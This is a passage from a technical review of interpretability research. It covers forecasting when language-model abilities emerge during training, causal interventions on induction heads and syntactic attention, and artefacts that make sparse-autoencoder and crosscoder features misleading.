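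The paper solves the regression separately at each step, which gives the same result. The weights do not change from step to step, so the predicted curve is a fixed mixture of the other tasks' curves.

Here is an example with three tasks and invented numbers. The task set aside is to turn "child" into "CHILDREN". The other two are turning "child" into "children" and naming a country's currency. Suppose the "CHILDREN" task has a similarity of 0.8 to the plural task and 0.3 to the currency task, and those two have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. Ignoring λ, the weights are

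plural: (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.77

currency: (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.15

At 300 billion tokens, the prediction is 0.77 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.55.

| Tokens of training | Plural | Currency | Predicted "CHILDREN" | Actual "CHILDREN" | Plain average of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 300 billion | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
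| 500 billion | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 900 billion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The real mixtures are harder to interpret. In six of the nine models, s was above 3. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so every pair of tasks in those models has a similarity above 0.84. The regression therefore relies on small differences between large similarities and can give some tasks negative weights, so the idea that similar tasks have similar curves describes these calculations only loosely.

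### How accurate the predictions were

Across the nine models, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which measures whether they have the same shape. A predicted curve that is always half as high as the real one would still score 1, so the average error in accuracy is a useful second measure. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

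In OLMo-2-7B, the prediction for translating a French word into capitalised English had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 0.017, but the R² for translating English into capitalised French was only 0.51. The easier predictions may benefit from near-duplicates, since the mixture for one translation task can include the same translation in lower case or a capitalised translation from Spanish.

When the researchers allowed only simple tasks in the mixture, the average error rose in every model, from 0.105 to 0.240 overall. R² fell much less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and it rose in Pythia-410M and OLMo-2-13B. Simple tasks therefore predict the shape of a composite's curve nearly as well but often get its height wrong. The researchers conclude that learning to combine skills is a separate bottleneck, which would explain why composites share something that their parts lack. Part of the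 gap may instead come from the near-duplicates, since removing the composites removes them too.

The paper reports no result for a simple baseline, such as the average curve of all the other tasks. Most learning curves rise and then level off, so almost any two correlate. In the invented example, the plain average of the two tasks has an R² above 0.99, slightly higher than the mixture's 0.98, although its average error is three times as large. An R² of 0.68 to 0.84 therefore does not show that the function vectors helped. A stronger test would compare the real mixture with the average curve, with mixtures in which the vectors have been shuffled among the tasks, and with mixtures whose weights are based on the wording of the prompts.

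### A reconstruction after the fact

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* does not specify which checkpoint the vectors come from. Its equations use one vector per task for all of training, and computing that vector requires prompts that the model already answers correctly. The vectors must therefore come from a checkpoint where the model could do at least some of the task, most likely a late one. No one could have computed them before the ability appeared.

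Even with the vectors, the method cannot predict a task's accuracy ahead of time, because predicting it at 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' measured accuracy at that same point. The method could spare researchers from testing one task at every checkpoint, provided they have tested it once near the end of training and tested the others throughout.

The researchers dropped tasks whose accuracy barely changed, leaving 26 of the 38 composites. The dropped tasks were mostly ones that involved reversing a word, which the models never learned. The evaluation therefore could not test whether the method would wrongly predict that a model would learn a task it never learned.

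A real forecast would combine vectors from an early checkpoint, including vectors from prompts that the model gets wrong, with learning curves from an earlier run. The shared order of emergence suggests that such curves might transfer between models. But the vectors would have to improve on simply predicting that the new model will learn the tasks in the same order as the earlier one, which doesn't require looking inside either model.

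### Predicting success on individual questions

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's current performance from its internal activity. The probe is a small transformer that reads the model's hidden states (the residual stream after each layer) as the model processes a question, then predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. On six benchmarks for OLMo-3-7B, the probe had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for both a linear probe and a predictor based on the model's loss. It also cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from about 47 minutes to three.

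A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUC of 0.75 at the last checkpoint. Researchers can therefore train the probe once and reuse it on later checkpoints, which takes little compute. This doesn't amount to a forecast made at step 200,000, because the probe uses the hidden states of the checkpoint it evaluates.

The probe may also have learned which questions are hard, rather than how capable the model is. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters, and its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe predicted a fall from 0.52 to only 0.46, and its AUC barely changed. Both results would be expected if the probe mainly ranks questions by difficulty. Comparing it with a predictor that uses only the question text would show how much the hidden states add.

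Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, made that kind of comparison for a different target. They trained probes to tell questions in knowledge subjects from questions in reasoning subjects, using five models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. On subjects not used in training, the probes had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.78 to 0.81. Under matched conditions, probes using the model's activity outperformed classifiers using simple letter patterns in the prompt by only 0.017 to 0.070, which was not statistically significant. The result doesn't rule out a moderate advantage, but it shows how much of a signal found inside a model can come from the wording of the prompt.

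Accuracy rose during training in both OLMo 3 and Apertus, but the separation between their internal representations of the two kinds of question fell in OLMo 3 (from 0.275 to 0.156 in the residual stream) and rose in Apertus (from 0.252 to 0.323). A forecaster who had learned from Apertus that separation rises with accuracy would have been wrong about OLMo 3.

### Early signs inside the model and in its answers

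Some measurements change before an ability appears. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa tracked the effective rank of the final layer's activity on each task's prompts. In every case, effective rank fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The low point always came before the model reached 50% accuracy on hard tasks, but models learned easy tasks during the fall, so there was no warning.

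This is weak evidence that the fall predicts learning. The fall came at about the same time for every task, so the lead time depends mainly on how late the model learns the task. The models also learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size, and training stopped early for one of the other two, so there were almost no failures to test the prediction against. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps for logical deduction in Pythia-2.8B, but that comes from one model and 26 prompts.

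Billa also found that the probability the models assigned to the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Billa does not count this as acquiring the ability, since accuracy was typically still between 0% and 15% at that point. But a forecaster wants a sign that appears before the ability does, so an internal measurement should have to outperform this probability as well as the accuracy curve.

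Behaviour may give less warning for copying. Dong reports that the copying curve in Pythia is almost flat before the ability appears, so extending the curve would not predict when that happens. An attention score read at step 512 predicted the timing in six models with a median error of 12.8%. This result has the same limitation as Dong's other forecasts, because the Pythia models all learn to copy at nearly the same step. Dong also found that the models scored below chance on multiple-choice tests before the ability appeared, which would be a behavioural warning sign if the pattern holds up.

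### Comparing the predictors on 278 training runs

The most direct comparison comes from Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower task) to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups.

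The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park tried to predict it with measurements taken before fine-tuning:

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Correlation with later accuracy | Good runs among the 27 or so ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 |
| Linear probe for the answer | 0.32 | 7 |
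| Geometric summaries, including effective rank | at most 0.16 in size | 2 to 3 |

Only 15 of the 278 runs counted as good, so choosing 27 at random would find one or two. The probe's shortlist included the most good runs, but its advantage over the loss could be due to chance, and the loss had the stronger correlation over all the runs. Neither measurement is reliable, since even the probe's shortlist missed eight of the good runs, and most of the runs on it were not good. Effective rank did poorly, which is a further reason to doubt that it can predict abilities in general.

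The probe's correlation rose to 0.64 when Yang and Park limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's representations. The probe may therefore measure what a model can learn with the representations it already has, which ordinary fine-tuning often alters.

Measuring a model's behaviour early in fine-tuning can also help predict the outcome. In the same experiment, accuracy after the first 4% of fine-tuning already separated the runs that would generalise from those that would not. *TuneAhead* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, combining a description of the training data with measurements from a short trial run. Over more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs, this method predicted the results better than extending the early curve or testing a smaller model. Trial runs longer than about 100 steps added little. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream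 Tasks?* (2026) likewise recommends testing checkpoints on a small sample of the target task, after finding that general measurements taken during pretraining tracked performance poorly.

### What another training run can predict

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested whether researchers can predict which math problems a model will improve on during post-training, the stage after pretraining. The study covers two base models, 18 post-trained versions of them, and problems that the base models solved at most about 10% of the time. Independent runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. From this consistency, Duan estimates that an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the runs' average gains.

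The predictors available before training did much worse. They included how often the base model solved a problem and how probable it found a correct solution. For a single new run, the gains of one existing run from a different research group were a better guide:

| Predictor of a new run's gains | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| One existing run | 0.52 | 0.34 |
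| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Part of the existing run's advantage is an artefact of how gains are calculated. A gain is the score after post-training minus an estimate of the base model's score. If both runs share an estimate that is too low on some problem by chance, both seem to have gained more on it, and their gains look more alike than they are. Duan measured this effect by using separate estimates for the two runs. The existing run was still ahead, with correlations of 0.37 against 0.28 for the first model and 0.28 against 0.16 for the second.

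Duan's signals all measure the model's behaviour, not its internal activity, so the result does not show that internal predictors would fail. It does give them a baseline to beat, because a probe that predicts gains better than the base model's pass rate may still be less accurate than looking up what happened in an earlier run.

An earlier run helps only if it started from the same base model. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' gains had a correlation of just 0.25. A good internal predictor would be most useful to a developer who is post-training a new model for the first time and has no such run.

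## Changing training to test whether early structure causes later ability

Anyone who wants to speed up, delay or prevent an ability needs to know whether an early structure causes it. Researchers have tested this, mostly in small models, by intervening on induction heads and on attention to grammatical relations during training.

### What a saved checkpoint cannot show

Ablating a checkpoint can miss a structure that the model needed only to learn. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Ranadive and colleagues (2023) that neurons responding to a single class in image classifiers were necessary only early in training.

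Measuring a component at many checkpoints does not solve the problem, because the other components affect how fast it learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model in three parts. A version with one number per part is enough to show the effect:

loss = ½ · (1 − a·b·c)²

speed at which a grows = (1 − a·b·c) · b · c

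If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a initially grows at a speed of about 0.01. If the experimenter instead fixes b and c at their final value of 1, a initially grows about 90 times as fast. In a normal run, all three numbers stay small for a long time and the loss barely moves. Then each number's growth speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops suddenly.

A researcher could also take the checkpoints of the normal run, set *b* and *c* to 1 in each, and measure the loss. The loss would still drop suddenly, because the small values of *b* and *c* slowed the learning of *a* during training. Only a run with *b* and *c* fixed from the start shows that *a* can be learned smoothly.

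### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues call this method clamping. They applied it to two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

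The researchers then trained new models in which parts of the circuit worked perfectly from the first step:

| Part supplied from the start | Course of the training loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Nearly the same |
| The whole previous-token step, including copying that token's identity forward | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
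| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Nearly smooth decline |
| The induction head's attention to the correct label | Smooth decline |

The sudden drop therefore seems to come from three parts that slow one another's learning: the previous-token step, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label. Earlier explanations focused on the first two. Changing the data supported the distinction between matching and copying. Adding more characters to tell apart delayed matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit.

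Howe predicted when induction would appear from a head's attention to the previous token, but in the experiment in the table's second row, supplying that attention from the start hardly changed the learning curve. The tasks are too different for this to be a direct test of Howe's rule, but the result suggests that an early sign can predict an ability accurately even if producing the sign sooner would not make the ability appear earlier. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys did make induction appear earlier, but they also supplied the preceding token's content.

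The clamps did not isolate their targets perfectly. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. The clamp on the whole previous-token step also gave the second layer the current and preceding tokens separately, whereas a normal residual stream adds them together. This made the remaining task easier and may account for some of the speed-up.

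The model needed an induction head to form, but it did not need any particular one. In another set of runs, they removed all but one of the eight second-layer heads from the start. Whichever head remained, the model learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, head 3 was the first induction head to form and became the strongest. Keeping only that head in the finished model gave about 98% accuracy, but so did removing only that head.

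The single-head runs also only partly predicted the order in which heads form together. Head 3 formed first in the full model and was the fastest by itself, but head 1, which formed second in the full model, was the third slowest by itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of head 3 may have helped head 1 form sooner.

### Training only three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* tests how much of a model is unnecessary for induction. Its task also consists of items, labels and a final query. The model has 28·D² trainable parameters, where D is the length of each item's vector, or 114,688 if D is 64.

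The paper proves that these parameters can change in only 19 coordinated ways, each described by a single number. The proof assumes that all parameters start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. By the end of ordinary training, three of the 19 numbers are much larger than the rest:

- One makes each label attend to the item before it.
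- Another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches.
- The last sends that label to the output.

The researchers then trained a model in which only these three numbers could change. The three followed nearly the same course as before, but grew slightly faster, so none of the other 16 had helped the induction head form. This experiment applies a keep-only test to learning. The test is unusually complete because, in theory, the 19 numbers cover everything the model can learn.

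The result may not extend to language models. This model has only one task, and its design stores each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream, so features do not interfere with each other. A language model learns many things at once in a shared space, where other structures could help or hinder induction. The researchers also chose the three numbers after seeing which ones grew, so the experiment explains induction in this model but would not have predicted it.

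The paper proves that when only the three numbers are trainable, they always emerge in the same order. It also proves that the total time induction takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context roughly quadruples it.

### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

In both of those experiments, the induction circuit solves the whole task, so the structure and the ability are almost the same thing. Chen and colleagues tested a broader ability in a more realistic model. They trained BERT on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, with three random seeds per condition.

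Some of BERT's attention heads come to link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. To measure this, the researchers took the best head for each type of relation and counted how often it attended most to the correct related word. They tested the model's grammar with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should assign a higher probability to the first.

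The attention score rose abruptly at around step 20,000, and grammar accuracy rose soon afterwards, which suggested that the two were linked. But across 25 finished public BERT models with different random seeds, the attention score did not correlate with grammar accuracy.

To intervene, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatical neighbours)

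For each pair of neighbours, the term uses the largest attention weight in any head, in both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows grammar accuracy, for which chance is 50%, and the usual loss, which excludes the added term.

| Attention between grammatical neighbours | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
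|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

By the batch settings, 100,000 steps is about 13 billion tokens. (The paper gives 13 million, which does not fit those settings.)

Suppressing the attention throughout training reduced grammar accuracy by 7 percentage points at step 100,000 and 13 points at step 300,000. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The suppressed models stayed above chance, so the abstract's claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities is too strong. The paper's conclusion qualifies this claim by noting that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

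Encouraging the attention did not clearly improve grammar and made the loss much worse. Grammar may need only a certain amount of this attention. In the encouraged runs, grammar accuracy began to rise sharply before the attention score had levelled off.

Brief suppression made learning slightly faster at most. Models whose suppression ended after 3,000 steps had a loss 0.02 lower than ordinary models at step 100,000, with no significant difference in grammar. By step 300,000, the two had the same loss. The researchers also chose 3,000 steps from several release times because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, which biases the comparison in favor of suppression.

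Longer suppression had a more lasting effect. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models found another way to reduce the loss, apparently by relying more on distant words. Attention to grammatical neighbours soon formed if the researchers lifted the penalty well before this point, but if they lifted it well afterwards, the attention score never rose abruptly. Lifting the penalty while the models were making this switch produced the worst models. What a model learns early can therefore affect which structures it forms later, even after the penalty is removed.

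The penalty probably changed more than grammatical attention. Related words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general, which could have harmed their grammar too. Penalising attention between equally close but unrelated words would help separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely associated structure might be responsible, but they note that grammar always improved after the attention formed, even when they changed its timing.

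### Adding and removing influential text

Researchers can also speed up or slow down a circuit's formation by changing the training text, without altering the model or its loss function. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, which they retrained so they could save checkpoints more often.

They first estimated how much each training example strengthened one induction head. Let f be the amount by which the head raises the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. Then

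influence of an example = −(gradient of f)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on that example)

Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's parameters only. H describes how the loss curves as those parameters change, and the researchers approximated it. The influence is positive if giving the example more weight in training would increase f. The most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, program code, and strings of meaningless characters.

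The researchers then retrained the models with changes to roughly the most influential tenth of the examples from the period when the head formed. Ignoring the gradients from these examples delayed or weakened the head, while repeating the examples made it form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. In a stricter control, the researchers added examples that matched the influential ones in repeated word pairs and triples, entropy and type of source. The influential examples still had the largest effect, so repeated phrases alone do not explain their influence.

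The chosen examples mainly affected how fast the head formed, and the scores eventually reached similar levels with or without them. Induction kept strengthening even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during the transition. Influential examples taken from before, during or after the transition also worked about equally well when the researchers inserted them during it. The head's formation does not seem to depend on a few special examples appearing at a particular time.

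In-context learning changed along with the head, and Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that the two are linked. They measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference, which HAPAX showed mostly reflects copying. Repetitive text could also strengthen other mechanisms that use repetition, and they acknowledge that such confounders are possible. The experiment is good evidence that the text affects both the head and copying, but weaker evidence that the head accounts for the whole change in copying.

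Examples selected for one induction head also influenced other induction heads, about ten times as much as they influenced other kinds of head. In the 14-million-parameter model, the intervention mostly moved the induction heads' scores in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened, one by 0.26, while others grew stronger. Tracking only the chosen head could therefore exaggerate the damage to the circuit as a whole.

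In three Pythia models, faster induction had no measurable benefit for loss on Wikipedia text or recall of facts. Both followed nearly the same course with the added examples as without them, which also suggests that the examples did not harm these broader abilities.

A small model can help choose text for a larger one. The team had a language model describe the patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's 2,000 most influential examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% in all four sizes of model. In the largest, it raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521.

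### An early head start followed to 100 billion tokens

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, applied the same influence scores in a much longer experiment. They used a 350-million-parameter model to select text that helps an induction circuit form, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on that text for the first 1.2 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run. The first 40% of the selected text ranked highly for both the previous-token step and matching, and the rest ranked highly for matching alone.

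The comparison run used the same examples but spread the selected text throughout training. It also had the same starting parameters and the same mix of code, books, web pages and other sources. This rules out extra data as an explanation, though the early text could still have helped for reasons unrelated to induction.

Matching developed sooner in the run with the early text. At 100 billion tokens, that run had a perplexity of 12.50, compared with 12.56 for the ordinary run. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The run with the early text had already passed the ordinary run's final perplexity at 82 billion tokens. But the ordinary run's perplexity fell by less than 1% between 75 and 100 billion tokens, so even a 0.4% difference corresponds to many tokens.

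At 3 billion tokens, the researchers compared three pairs of runs with different starting parameters, and the early text lowered perplexity by 1.0%, 1.6% and 1.3%. The early benefit is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence that it lasts to 100 billion tokens comes from a single pair of runs.

The ability most closely tied to the induction circuit improved less consistently than perplexity. The researchers measured how well the models predicted repeated word pairs whose first word had also been followed by other words earlier in the text. At 3 billion tokens, the early text improved these predictions in two of the three comparisons and made them slightly worse in the third. If a better induction circuit were driving the overall gain, these predictions should show the clearest benefit.

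By 100 billion tokens, the advantage in matching had disappeared, but the advantage in perplexity remained. The researchers measured matching against a reference from the ordinary run at 0.8 billion tokens. That reference may be a poor guide to the finished models, because none of the top eight heads at 0.3 billion tokens were still in the top eight at the end. Perhaps the early circuit helped the model learn other things sooner, and those gains outlasted the circuit. The selected text might also be useful for early training regardless of which circuits it strengthens.

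An experiment with 160-million-parameter models partly separates the effect of text order from the effect of content. All the models received the same selected text early, but in different orders. After 2.5 billion tokens, perplexity was 7.669 in the intended order, 7.687 with the two kinds of text mixed, and 7.702 in the reverse order. This supports the idea that order matters, but the differences are at most 0.4%, and each order was run only once. On web text, the ranking was reversed.

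*What Should Data Teach?* also tests a later ability in two 350-million-parameter models. One received the circuit-forming text early in a 3-billion-token pretraining run, and the other received the same text in the ordinary order. Both models learned 640 facts and were then trained on when to answer from memory and when to answer from a passage that contradicts it. Each test paired two questions about one fact, one instructing the model to give the remembered answer and the other to give the passage's answer. A model that ignored the instruction would get no pairs right.

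The model with the early text got 5.3% of the 1,920 pairs right, compared with 3.4% for the other (about 101 pairs versus 65). Its memory for the facts had also improved more during the fact-learning stage. This is the study's most direct sign that early training on circuit-forming text can help a model learn something different later. However, both scores are low, and the result comes from a single pair of training runs. Researchers could test whether the circuit itself was responsible by giving two models the same early text and using clamping to keep induction heads from forming in one.

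## Whether the features belong to the model or to the dictionary

Attention heads are part of a language model, but features come from an SAE or crosscoder that researchers train separately. A claim such as "this feature formed at step 1,000" may therefore describe the language model or only the dictionary, and control experiments show that the two are easy to confuse.

### Readable features in untrained networks

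In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. One version was the checkpoint at step 0. In others, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

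A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

A random network can produce readable features because it still turns each token into a consistent vector. Suppose the input is a sum of a few word directions, x = D·z, where z lists how much of each is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

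W·x = (W·D)·z

The directions change, but the same few amounts in z still describe the result. An SAE can find the new directions, and a reader would label one of them "century". In tests with small random networks, nonlinear layers seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps sharpen it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains their results in transformers.

A feature that is "present at initialisation" may therefore reflect the text and the architecture more than learning. This applies to most of the initialisation features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, which respond to particular tokens. The token can be read from the model's activity, but finding a feature with the same label at the end of training does not show that the model kept using the same feature.

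One measurement did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. A feature that depends on context, such as one that fires only when a phrase repeats, is much harder to attribute to a random network than a feature for one word is.

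### Different features from the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the starting parameters. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. By this test, two of the SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer SAE training.

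Studies that train a separate SAE on each checkpoint need a baseline for how many features two SAEs share when trained on the same checkpoint. Suppose that baseline is 42%, and the SAEs for steps 50,000 and 60,000 share 38% of their features. Then nearly all of the apparent 62% turnover comes from the dictionaries.

Two SAEs can capture the same information even when their features don't match. Across their 96 GPT-2 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE when features were matched by output direction alone. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared still occupied much the same region of the model's activity space in every SAE. An SAE can divide the same information differently each time it is retrained, just as two people can describe positions on the same map using north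 and east or northeast and northwest.

This matters for the early word-fragment features, such as the one for "-ists", that *Crosscoding Through Time* linked to subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2, 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. The models and dictionaries differ, so this only suggests that a second crosscoder might divide the early plural information into different fragments.

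### How a crosscoder can give the wrong date

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem, but its sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* shows this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

Suppose a feature truly adds a vector of length c to the model's activity at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with length s. With the standard penalty, this feature contributes

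(c − s)² + λ · s

to the loss at that checkpoint. The loss is lowest at s = c − λ/2, or at s = 0 if c is smaller than λ/2. Take λ = 2 and an activity of 5 at every checkpoint. Dividing each length by 5 gives the decoder norm. The strengths in this example are invented:

| Step | True length c | Rebuilt length s | Norm without the penalty | Norm with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
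| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 143,000 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At step 512 the feature has 16% of its final strength, but its norm is zero. If a feature counts as present when its norm is above 0.3, the penalty makes this one appear at step 5,000 instead of step 1,000. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions. That protects strong features late in training but could still suppress weak early ones, so their probe check matters.

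The other artefact splits one feature into two. A shared feature that adds a vector of length 4 at each of two checkpoints has a penalty of λ · (4 + 4). Replacing it with two features of the same length, one for each checkpoint, gives the same penalty. The crosscoder may therefore show one feature disappearing as another appears, even though the model had the same feature throughout. This could explain some of the features for repeated text that replaced one another in Pythia-160M.

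### Repairs for crosscoders

The Gemma researchers detect both problems with a method called Latent Scaling. Adapted to an early and a late checkpoint, it takes a feature's activity fᵢ on each token i and its late output vector d, then finds the multiple β that best fits the early model's activity hᵢ:

β(early) = the value of β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β · fᵢ · d − hᵢ‖²

The same calculation on the late model gives β(late). A ratio β(early) / β(late) near zero suggests that the feature is new, and a ratio near one suggests that both models have it. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its leftover error shows why a shared feature was wrongly identified as new. A feature that the penalty has shrunk away remains in the error, while a split feature appears in the reconstruction because other features represent it.

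In the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed these tests. Most of the false cases disappeared when the crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest contributions in each batch and does not penalise their size.

Latent Scaling suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. It checks the early model for a feature's output direction from the later model. In Pythia, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, so a feature that already existed but pointed elsewhere would get a ratio near zero. Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint would be safer when the checkpoints are far apart.

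Crosscoders can also have the opposite bias, toward shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models uses the limited number of active features more efficiently than a feature specific to one. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve most of the dictionary for features that differ and add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activity. Across ten fine-tuned models, this method recovered small changes that ordinary crosscoders missed. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an SAE directly on the difference. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Across a long stretch of pretraining, though, the difference would also include the rotation of every feature that had kept its function.

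### Distortion from very large activations

In some transformers, a few values in the residual stream, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in ten models. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, a single direction accounted for 93–96% of the variance in activity.

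A Top-k SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose it must supply 100 units along the direction. One feature aligned with the direction can do this with an activity of 100. Two features with output vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, where the first number is the part along the dominant direction and the second is the part perpendicular to it. If each has an activity of 83.3, their parts along the direction add up to 100, and their perpendicular parts of 66.7 and −66.7 cancel. Ablating one of the two features leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled, which can seriously damage the model's predictions. The ablated feature then looks very important, although another SAE may not contain it.

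Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the loss. In the three Pythia models, only 9–10% of the top 50 features had a match in an SAE trained with another seed, far below the rate for the dictionary as a whole. This lack of matches mostly affected features at the top of the ranking, and it was absent from the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounted for only 11% of the variance.

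The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. An SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies in the rest of the activity:

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − share of the dominant direction)

In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction holds 93.4% of the variance, so an SAE that leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained would leave about 15% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

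The proposed fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In every affected model, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another SAE to at least 73%. In crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, it raised the share from 3–4% to 83–93%. For an existing SAE, leaving out the 1–4% of features that partly align with the dominant direction works nearly as well.

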